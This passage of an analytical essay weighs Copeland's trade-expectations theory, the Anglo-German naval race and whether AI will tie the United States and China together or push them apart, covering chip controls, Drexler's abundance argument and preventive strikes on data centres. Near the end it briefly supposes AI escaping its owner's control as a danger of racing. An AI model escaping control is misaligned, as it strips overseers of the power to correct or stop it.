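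The result is weaker evidence against the liberal theory than it appears, because a list of crises leaves out any crisis that trade prevented. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, gave as an example of such an omission the relations between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. This omission matters here because the relationship became so secure that British ministers stopped counting American battleships. Copeland pointed out that he had included doubtful cases that counted against him, but the list still leaves out countries that traded and never came close to fighting.

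Morelli and Sonno make the same criticism and test it statistically. They divide the imports that two countries buy from each other by the total imports of both, then re-run an earlier study of militarised disputes with this measure. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from each other had fewer disputes, though the effect was weaker between countries farther apart. They conclude that the liberal theory deserves more credit than Copeland gives it. But the measure is based on current trade, so the result is not evidence against the view that expectations also matter.

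Fordham also thought that Copeland had improved the liberal theory instead of replacing it. He argued that a government that fears losing trade ought to care about the trade it will lose in future, and that scholars use today's figures only because they are available. Copeland answered that liberals leave out the cost of adjusting to a break in trade, and that they assume leaders care about welfare, while his theory assumes they care about national power. Whether his theory counts as liberal makes little difference to the Anglo-German case.

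Their disagreement over domestic politics matters more. Copeland assumes that leaders pursue the security of the state and concludes that pressures at home are hardly ever the main reason a country goes to war. He does give politics in the partner country a large role, because it affects whether that country will keep trading. On this view, British elections should have influenced German policy more than German elections did. This looks wrong for the fleet, because German leaders could have been quite relaxed about British tariffs and still faced pressure to build from shipyards and the navy's supporters at home.

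Maass also pointed out that Copeland's theory describes trade between two countries, whereas many of his cases concern great powers competing for a third region. Anglo-German friction came partly from such competition, as in Morocco. Copeland replied that third countries are among his six developments, because a quarrel over one of them can damage confidence between the two main partners. Including them makes the theory more realistic but makes it harder to say in advance which countries' expectations to look at.

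### The 2024 book

In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland applies a revised version of his theory, which he calls dynamic realism, to American foreign policy from the Revolution to the rivalry with China. He now divides each great power's trade into three realms: countries it dominates politically and militarily, neutral countries that trade with everyone, and the sphere of a rival great power. He assumes that every great power tries to expand beyond its first realm, and that these attempts bring great powers into conflict. Before 1914 Germany had a small first realm and sold mostly in the other two, which left it more exposed than Britain, which had a huge empire.

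In 1898, European powers were dividing up Africa and pressing for privileges in China, and American leaders feared being shut out. Copeland thinks this fear pushed President McKinley towards war with Spain, coaling stations and a stronger navy. Germany passed its first Navy Law the same year, with similar arguments about world markets, but Britain came to regard the American navy as harmless and the German one as its main danger. So even a genuine fear of closed markets does not determine how other countries will react to the ships built because of it. Distance and the choice of opponent also mattered.

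The revised theory also holds that a government will expect less from future trade with a rival that it thinks is becoming irrational or cares more about glory than safety. Crowe, a British official, made that kind of judgement when he remarked on the emperor's temperament, though he was writing about security and not about access to German markets.

Reviews of Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* have been mixed. Writing for Air University Press, the US Air Force officer Daniel McGuire praises the historical chapters but finds the survey of earlier research thin. He also thinks the diagrams of a contest between two powers are too simple, and that Copeland is slow to hold China responsible for its part in the rivalry. Nathaniel Smith, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, is more persuaded. He draws the lesson that worsening the trade prospects of a rival in decline could provoke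 a violent response, as with Japan in 1941, and criticises the tariffs that President Biden put on Chinese goods in May 2024. The advice not to worsen a rival's trade prospects is sensible for a government that faces a dependent rival with few alternatives. But Germany in 1910 had a wide choice of customers, and Britain was already following the advice by keeping its market open.

### Expectations and the size of a fleet

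Copeland's theory predicts when a dependent country will give up on trade and turn to threats, arms or war. It doesn't cover shipyards, gun works or building times, so a naval planner can't use it to work out how many ships to expect.

In the fleet formula used earlier, expectations about trade could change the number of ships Britain needed only by changing the chance of war, which has a small effect on that number. Suppose that German fear of closed markets had doubled the chance of war, from 5 to 10 per cent. If a binding promise of British free trade had removed that fear entirely, Britain would have needed about three fewer ships against thirteen German ones. Under the 60 per cent standard, it would have needed the same number as before.

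The theory is also hard to apply to Britain, which did most of the building. Copeland focuses on the more dependent country, but Britain and Germany depended on each other almost equally. British planners did worry about future access to trade, but their fear was that the German fleet could stop imports from the rest of the world. Expecting better trade with Germany would not have removed that danger while the German fleet existed.

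## Would AI make rival powers need each other more or less?

AI could make the United States and China much richer while leaving each with less to lose from a break with the other. Automation lets a country make more goods at home, but AI also needs chips and minerals that only a few foreign suppliers can provide. In late 2026 both governments are using these goods to put pressure on each other, and most of their newest measures seem likely to reduce their dependence on each other.

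### Wealth and dependence

The commercial peace depends on how much a country would lose if trade stopped. A country's total wealth doesn't determine that loss, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

| | National income | Loss if trade with the rival stops | Loss as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| With AI, most goods made at home | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| With AI, chips and services bought from the rival | 200 | 30 | 15% |

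The first row is close to the upper limit for Britain and Germany in 1913. In the other two rows, AI has doubled the country's income, but the reason for keeping the peace has shrunk in one and tripled in the other. The share of income lost probably matters more than the absolute loss, because what a government could win or lose by fighting is likely to grow with the economy too. The abundance argument, that very rich countries have little left to fight over, is a separate claim.

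Economists disagree widely about how much richer AI will make people. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which is near the bottom of the range, estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work and that a little under a quarter of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work, would be profitable to automate within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of that work by about 15 per cent, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Also in 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States and Britain, or roughly 4 to 14 per cent in total after ten years.

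The research group Epoch AI has published models in which machines can do almost any job and the economy can grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Ten years of 30 per cent growth would make an economy nearly fourteen times as large.

The low estimates are based on the kinds of task that chatbots could help with a few years ago. AI systems can now do much more, so those estimates are probably too low. The highest ones depend on machines also replacing people in physical work, without being limited by shortages of energy or materials. But all of these are estimates of output, and they don't show which row of the table the United States and China will end up in.

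### Chips, services and shared research

The strongest reason to expect AI to make rival powers more dependent on each other is the chip supply chain. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call a good "dependency-strategic" if it has few substitutes and its supply is concentrated enough for an adversary to cut it off. Their examples include integrated circuits since 1980 and the nitrate that Germany imported from Chile for explosives until the British blockade stopped it in the First World War. American firms design the most advanced AI chips, Taiwan is central to making them, and Dutch and Japanese firms sell much of the machinery. China supplies rare earths, metals that chip and car factories need.

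*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advanced chips may come to define a country's power. Enough chips running capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country could buy labour by buying chips. If so, losing access to chips would harm a country far more than losing German toys or herring harmed any country in 1914.

Trade in chips can also bind countries together on friendly terms. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without licences, and the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match this with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Each country now has something to lose, but the two were already military partners, so the agreement is weak evidence about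 whether AI would tie rivals together.

AI services probably create less dependence than chips. A company that rents a foreign model over the internet would lose access overnight if the two countries quarrelled, but it could usually switch to another model, much as a Hamburg coffee merchant could find another buyer. A company that has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can keep running the model whatever the seller's government does.

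Shared research creates even less dependence. Ding and Dafoe point out that the benefits of basic medical research spread easily to rival countries. Both sides gain, but a government that can still read its rival's published papers after a quarrel has no strong reason to avoid quarrelling. Access to unpublished work and to each other's laboratories would give it more reason, because a quarrel could end that access.

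### Automation and home production

AI could make rival powers need each other less, partly because much trade in manufactured goods depends on differences in labour costs, and automation would remove a good part of them. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $2 in labour abroad and $10 at home, and shipping it costs $1. Importing the shirt saves $7. If a robot can sew it for $1 in either country, importing it costs $1 more than making it at home.

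In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), robots take over mining, farming, manufacturing and defence, and cheap solar power reduces the need to import energy. Governments that want to be self-sufficient give up trade even where it would still be cheaper. Each country then treats the others as expendable and expects them to do the same, so all of them prepare for war and frighten one another into preparing more. The scenario is meant to show one way that AI could lead to a catastrophe, and the paper includes no data for it. The early steps are plausible, but the later ones assume that nothing else, such as alliances or fear of nuclear weapons, would hold governments back.

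Raw materials would also matter more than the scenario implies. Robots can't mine metals a country doesn't have, and building many more machines would increase the demand for minerals. Solar power also carries a supply risk, because China has proposed controlling exports of twelve solar technologies, including some for making polysilicon, the raw material for panels. But installed panels work for decades, so a country that lost its supplier would have years to find another, whereas Japan in 1941 had to decide what to do before its oil ran out.

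The most likely result is less trade overall, with the remaining trade concentrated in a few goods that are hard to replace. That combination would be bad for peace, because fewer exporters would have a reason to lobby against a war, while each government could still hurt the other by withholding something vital. Feng and colleagues estimate that doubling trade cuts the chance of military conflict by about 30 per cent. If the effect also worked in reverse, halving trade would raise the chance by roughly 40 per cent, so a pair of countries with a 1 per cent yearly risk would then face about 1.4 per cent.

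### American and Chinese trade in late 2026

In 2025, Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in South Korea to a truce in their countries' trade war. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump lowered tariffs, and China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again and pause controls on rare earths. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027.

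China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, effective the next day. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China continued to suspend a 24 per cent tariff on American goods and kept a 10 per cent tariff in place. China's tariff commission said the extension would support a "relatively stable and predictable environment" for business, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Bessent said the extension gave the two governments more time to see what they could do. They have proposed US$60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but have not finalised them.

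American tariffs are less settled. Courts struck down those Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and his administration says it will replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. China has said it will adjust its own tariffs in response. Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

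Those controls now matter more than tariffs. The United States has blocked sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, which are a step below the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Trump said this would support American jobs and manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

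Later measures tightened controls. On 31 May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they also need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Quartz 2026). On 16 November it issued a rule restricting the rental of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. The relaxed policy of January covers chips that score below 21,000 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*), so the limit equals more than 570 of them, a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies.

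The same rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. The rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. The department said it wanted to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions through third countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction."

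China has export controls of its own. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, in retaliation for American measures, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Under the truce it has suspended some of its controls on critical minerals, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 more technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict models with certain world-leading abilities or with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable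 numbers in a model). At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, exceed that size.

The draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public. The list is not yet final, but the newsletter ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

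China's commerce ministry said the revision was meant to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, gave a franker reason. They said China used to rely on imported technology, but now that it exports technology too, it has core technology to protect.

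### What each side can expect

In Copeland's theory, dependence favours peace only if leaders expect trade to stay open, so it matters how long each of these measures will last.

| Measure | Effect on trade | End date |
|---|---|---|
| China's suspension of its 24 per cent tariff | Keeps it open | 10 January 2027 |
| China's waivers for critical minerals | Keep it open | 10 January 2027 |
| Deal on American coal | Keeps it open | 2028 |
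| Case-by-case licences for H200 chips | Partly open it | None, but officials can refuse any application |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Closes it | None |
| China's draft list of AI technologies | Would close it | None |

Most of the measures that keep trade open expire within weeks, while those that block it are permanent. An American car maker ordering magnets for the spring can't know whether its Chinese supplier will be allowed to ship them. A Chinese AI company can't count on getting H200 chips beyond the next application, and can expect that it will never get the best chips.

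The coal deal is the clearest promise that lasts more than a few months. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists it among the results of the September summit. But coal is easy to buy elsewhere, so the deal does little to reassure anyone about chips or rare earths. The newspaper column *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither government has tried to build mutual assurances and that both are preparing to win the next round. The table supports this, though the two governments have also been working on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which would be another kind of assurance.

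Britain never closed its market to Germany in peacetime before 1914, so one step was missing from the spiral that Copeland calls the trade-security dilemma. The United States and China have both taken that step for the goods they consider most dangerous to share. Copeland looks mainly at the more dependent country, but China needs American chips and the United States needs Chinese rare earths. Each therefore has a reason to fear being cut off and a means of cutting off the other.

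This mutual hold may have restrained Washington for a while. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, economic ties delayed a security measure, which the evidence on Anglo-German naval planning rarely shows. Even so, the department issued its rule on renting chips the day Trump left for Asia.

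### Do controls slow a rival?

American officials defend the controls as a way to keep China from training its best AI models on American chips. A country with fewer good chips has to train smaller models or spend longer training them, and it can run fewer AI agents. The controls seem to work to some extent, because Chinese companies have gone to the trouble of getting around them by renting American chips in Malaysia. They would have little reason to do that if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

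The opposing argument is that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers they would struggle to win from Nvidia in an open market, and that the revenue pays for better chips. Ding and Dafoe add that export restrictions often hold back innovation in the country that imposes them. American officials seem to accept some of this, since Kessler defended the H200 sales as good for American technology.

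The First World War offers evidence for this view. When the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates, German firms expanded a new process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Germany fought on until 1918. Britain, which had depended on German dyes, put public money into a new dye company in 1915. But the German process was already working in a factory when the war began, so the blockade sped up an industry that was nearly ready. Chips would be harder to replace, because China would need its own versions of a long chain of machines, materials and software, and nobody can be sure how much of that is nearly ready.

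China also wanted to be self-sufficient before the controls existed. Its 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025", gave priority to ten strategic industries. Ding and Dafoe note that a US government report of March 2018, one of the first moves in the trade war, mentioned the plan 116 times. China's effort to depend less on the United States thus became a reason for American trade restrictions, which gave China a stronger reason for the effort. Because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, it is hard to say how much of its progress the controls caused. It is equally hard to say how much progress they prevented, because Chinese companies kept obtaining American chips.

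Both arguments may be right over different periods. Controls could limit China's computing power for several years but eventually leave it with a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict. Whether the United States gains from this depends on how much those years are worth. Someone who expects economic growth of 30 per cent a year, or decisive military uses of AI, will value even a short lead very highly, while someone who expects gains closer to Acemoglu's estimate should worry more about permanently losing a large customer.

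### Whose share grows

A government may object to trade that makes its country richer if a rival gains more from it. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. By Crammond's count, for example, British trade doubled between 1888 and 1912 while German trade tripled. Both countries were much better off, but Britain's share of their combined trade fell from about 63 per cent to 53 per cent.

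AI could move shares much faster, and the most optimistic growth forecasts are the most alarming in this respect. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent, the first is 5 per cent larger after five years. If they grow at 30 and 20 per cent, it is 49 per cent larger, although the slower economy has grown to two and a half times its original size. The slower country's government could hardly describe that growth to its public as a disaster, but its defence ministry would notice the gap.

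The gains are unlikely to be even. The OECD estimated that some large rich economies would gain as much as 50 per cent less than the United States and Britain, because they have fewer of the industries that AI affects most and are slower to adopt it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries try to preserve their relative power for security, even if they have no wish to dominate. They warn that a government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may consider sabotaging the rival's data centres before it is too late. Sabotage would be an extreme response to faster economic growth alone, but they have in mind AI that also gives its owner a decisive weapon.

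The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter when a country can turn them into a military advantage worth using, and that governments can otherwise let a rival gain more. This fits Britain's behaviour quite well. It let German goods in freely for decades while Germany caught up in trade, and became alarmed when Germany spent some of the proceeds on battleships. AI makes commercial and military gains harder to tell apart, because the chips that run a company's accounts can also run cyberattacks or design weapons, and outsiders can't easily see which they are doing.

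The United States tries to manage this through its policy on H200 chips. An exporter has to show that selling the chips to China will not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The Commerce Department is willing to let China gain as long as American buyers come first. But these conditions protect the American lead in chips only until China can make enough good ones itself.

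## Would economic gains from AI change what defence planners assume?

Economic gains from AI would probably not change defence planners' assumptions much unless governments also stopped treating each other as rivals or agreed to inspect each other's AI. Growth would give countries more to lose in a war, and so more reason to avoid one, but it would also give a rival more chips, factories and money for weapons. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has argued in detail that abundance could calm rivalry, but even his argument relies on inspection and defensive weapons.

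### A thousand times richer

In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what rival powers would do if AI were about to multiply the world's resources by a thousand. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler has since extended the argument in blog posts. He claims that AI will bring enormous gains that rivals can share, and that a race for dominance puts those gains at risk. He expects leaders to see this eventually and change their defence plans.

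Drexler expects AI to automate research, including research on AI, and then design and manufacturing. This would create what he calls general implementation capacity, the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems quickly and in large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months.

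New technology takes time to become wealth, however. Drexler puts normal world growth at about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase would take 200 years. At 30 per cent a year, which some of Epoch AI's models exceed, it would take 26 years, and a tenfold increase would take nearly nine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports sceptics' objection that even the most brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production. A tenfold gain within a planner's working life is therefore a safer basis for the argument than a thousandfold one.

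### Would a rival settle for half?

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the talk, measures the value of resources by their logarithm. On this scale, doubling from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as doubling from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and AI multiplies the total by g. One country can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, assume that the fighting destroys the gains and leaves both countries where they began. With s as the chance of success, the attempt is worth making only if:

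s × ln(1.8g) > ln(g)

| Growth in total resources (g) | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt | Loser's resources if it succeeds, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | One-fifth |
| 1.5 times | 41% | Three-tenths |
| 10 times | 80% | Twice |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 200 times |

This supports Drexler. A government with a 60 per cent chance of success would try to take the larger share if resources were growing by half, but not if they were growing tenfold.

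On the formula's logarithmic scale, 90 per cent of the total is better than 50 per cent by 0.59, however large the total becomes. Growth therefore raises the loss from failure without raising the extra benefit of winning. Drexler concedes this in a footnote and answers that people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge windfall. He is probably right about individuals. But a government that felt 95 per cent sure of winning would still make the attempt in every row of the table, and a large lead in AI could make a government feel that sure.

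A defence ministry also looks at the last column differently, because it has to compare its forces with the rival's rather than with its own country's past. The loser in the bottom row is 200 times richer than before, but its rival has nine times its resources. Drexler accepts that the wish for power over others "remains problematic" for his argument.

Some goods will stay scarce even if AI brings large economic gains. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance*, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that AI cannot end scarcity, so conflicts of interest and incentives to misuse AI will continue. He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch's work on "positional goods", which are in fixed or nearly fixed supply. For example, AI could give every family a better house, but there would still be limited room for houses on any particular hill.

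Land is the clearest example for states. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that physical space on earth is likely to become more valuable as the economy grows, because nobody can make more of it. Drexler told a London audience that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. This may be true of fish and gas, which a rich country can replace, but it is less convincing for sea lanes, bases and sovereignty. Unclaimed resources could also cause trouble. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab resources in the solar system.

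### The temptation to cheat

Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that no government can be confident of winning such a race, because experts disagree about what AI will do next and states don't know what their rivals know. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had access to critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Confidence would also be dangerous, because a rival that believed it was losing might strike first. One option he mentions is a nuclear explosion high above the coast, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone.

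He puts the choice into a table of payoffs in Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Each number is a rough value for the country concerned.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95 each | A loses 100, B gains 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A gains 100, B loses 100 | Each gains or loses 100, and nobody knows which |

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because the winner would have been rich under cooperation anyway. Drexler says informed and rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but his own numbers do not quite support this. If B cooperates, A does better by seeking dominance, since 100 is more than 95. If B seeks dominance, A still does better by seeking it too, because an even chance of gaining or losing 100 averages zero, which is better than a certain loss of 100. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does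 better by cheating, whatever the other does.

The result changes if a bid for dominance is dangerous even when the other side does not compete. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, risks war, losing control of the system and concentrating power at home. They therefore see this as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

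If an unopposed bid for dominance has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster, also worth minus 100, its value drops from 100 to 60. Cooperation can then be A's better choice, but only if A is at least 74 per cent sure that B will cooperate too. Wealth makes cooperation attractive in this example, but A still needs a reason to believe that B will cooperate, and inspection is the most obvious way to get one.

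### Will leaders see it in time?

Drexler does not expect leaders to change course soon. In 2018 he said they would need "a hard shove from reality", such as visible explosive growth, and that experts should have new policies ready by then. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) recommends that states continue most of their competitive policies for now and prepare plans for a late change of direction. So even on his account, a planner in 2026 has no reason yet to change any assumption.

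Drexler lists three obstacles to cooperation, which are ignorance of the options, distrust, and the inertia of military establishments that exist to win. His remedy, "coercive cooperation", is to press a rival towards an arrangement that would benefit both. The pressure should consist mainly of warnings about where an arms race is heading, because these describe consequences that would follow anyway, whereas a threat works only if the rival believes it would be carried out. Norman Angell's argument against war gave neither side a reason to disarm first, and Drexler's warnings have the same weakness, because they have to persuade both governments at about the same time. They might still work better than Angell's argument, because an AI race could hurt the country that wins it.

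American officials currently treat the economic gains from AI as part of the contest between states. Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", a line quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. The AI strategy of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) makes AI a central pillar of national power. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, interprets that strategy as deliberately joining military modernisation, economic competitiveness and influence abroad. In their versions of the defence bill for 2026, the armed services committees of both houses of Congress directed the department to bring commercial AI into its work.

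*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article published by Marine Corps University, treats human-level AI as a weapon that would exceed nuclear weapons. The article contributes to a debate and is not official policy.

Public strategies are also written to win money and support, as were the memoranda Tirpitz attached to his navy laws, so they are imperfect evidence of what planners privately assume. They do show that the department sees no contrast between a rival's prosperity and its military strength. That view may go further than the evidence about China supports, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

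### Defensive weapons and inspection

Drexler builds on political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could bring about both conditions. Automated factories would produce enough defensive systems to overwhelm existing offensive weapons, and inspectors would check that nobody was building new ones. He does not claim that wealth alone would make a rival's weapons harmless.

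The inspections would use "structured transparency", which lets an inspector learn only agreed facts. The abstract of *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes tools for this, including redaction, limits on the number of questions an inspector can ask, filters on those questions, and AI that searches for suspicious patterns. An AI inspector in a drone factory might, for instance, report the number of long-range drones and delete the designs. The mutual shipyard visits that Churchill wanted to discuss in 1914 had the same purpose, but human visitors could not have erased their memory of what they saw.

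Drexler predicts that secure software will arrive first, then structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity, and finally the mass deployment of defensive systems. This order is a problem because, after the factories were ready but before the defences were deployed, each country could mass-produce offensive weapons and neither would be protected. This period would resemble Tirpitz's "danger zone", though with the advantage that inspection could begin before the factories were ready.

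Defence is also hard to keep harmless when both sides have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues include a missile shield among their possible superweapons, because a country that could stop every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation. Drexler's scheme therefore requires the two sides to deploy their defences together. If one side deployed first, its shield would look like preparation for an attack.

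### Krupp's workshops and today's data centres

Economic growth gives countries more to lose from a war, but it also increases what a rival could build. The Admiralty worried about Krupp's new gun workshops for this reason, and defence planners today have similar reasons to worry about data centres, since both are latent military capacity. The same chips can do civilian and military work, so the number serving a country's banks and shops also indicates how much computing power it could divert to war.

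Suppose a rival has a million advanced chips and uses 5 per cent of them for military work. A cautious planner assumes that the rival could use half of its chips, or 500,000, for military work in a crisis. If growth multiplies the stock by ten, the planner has to prepare for 5 million. The planner's figure would stay the same even if the rival cut its peacetime military share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent to show goodwill.

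Similarly, the formula for the best fleet size implies that if growth multiplies both the rival's possible fleet and the loss from defeat by ten, the best fleet is also ten times larger. The country has ten times the income, so it spends the same share on defence as before. That share falls only if war becomes less likely or the rival's military potential grows more slowly than its economy.

Krupp's new workshops were easy to interpret because they were for German military orders alone, whereas a data centre can serve almost any purpose. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a project to build superintelligent AI would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions in the past. This is plausible for a single enormous training project, but less so for AI that a country has already trained,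 which can run on ordinary commercial chips.

Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain an advantage by spreading human-level AI through its economy, even without leading its development. The abundance argument relies on the same spread, because AI kept in a government laboratory would not make goods cheaper. The uses of AI that create the most wealth are therefore likely to be the hardest to separate from military potential.

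### Where the comparison with battleships fails

The Admiralty badly overestimated the German fleet in 1909, even though it only had to count ships. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. A government may know roughly how many chips a rival has, but Drexler points out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Krupp could make only so many guns, which limited any estimate of the German fleet, but worst-case assumptions about AI have no such obvious limit.

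Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could both go to war expecting to win, because they had measured the military balance differently. Drexler thinks that uncertainty should instead make everyone cautious. Both could be right, since doubt about winning a war gives a head of government a reason to avoid it and a planner a reason to ask for more money. The result could be a peace in which both sides are more heavily armed.

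Software also changes much faster than warships. In 1909 the British cabinet thought it could wait a year for better information about German shipyards. If AI improved itself rapidly, a government that waited a year might act too late. But a country that had fallen behind could also catch up quickly, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

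Buying too many AI chips would also be a less costly mistake than buying too many battleships, because a government can rent out spare chips, whereas Britain had no civilian use for a surplus dreadnought. Waste is one of the few arguments finance ministers can use against a worst-case estimate, and it would be weaker against data centres than it was against battleships.

The most important difference from the naval race is nuclear weapons. British ministers thought they could not safely fall behind at sea, but China and the United States could each do appalling damage to an attacker even if their AI were inferior, so a planner in either country can tolerate being somewhat behind. Planners must then consider whether AI could take that protection away. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might find every mobile missile launcher, or make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines could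 no longer hide.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AI would alter the nuclear balance at all. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligent AI were behind them. His view is the safer guide for the next few years, since filling an ocean with sensors takes industry as well as intelligence. But in the longer run, the enormous productive capacity that Drexler expects could supply that industry.

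Unlike a battleship, AI could also escape its owner's control. Rendall and colleagues count this as a third danger of racing, along with being overtaken and starting a war. Leaders who took it seriously would have a reason for restraint that Tirpitz and Churchill lacked, regardless of how much richer AI made their countries.

### Attacking before it is too late

Several writers now discuss preventive attacks on AI projects, like the surprise attack on their fleet that many Germans feared before 1914. Supporters of an AI race assume that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike against data centres and chip factories, hoping that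 the war would stay small.

On their account, a country could race without a serious risk of this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Secrecy is unlikely at the scale required. The other two conditions describe the present fairly well, which may be why nobody has attacked a data centre for this reason.

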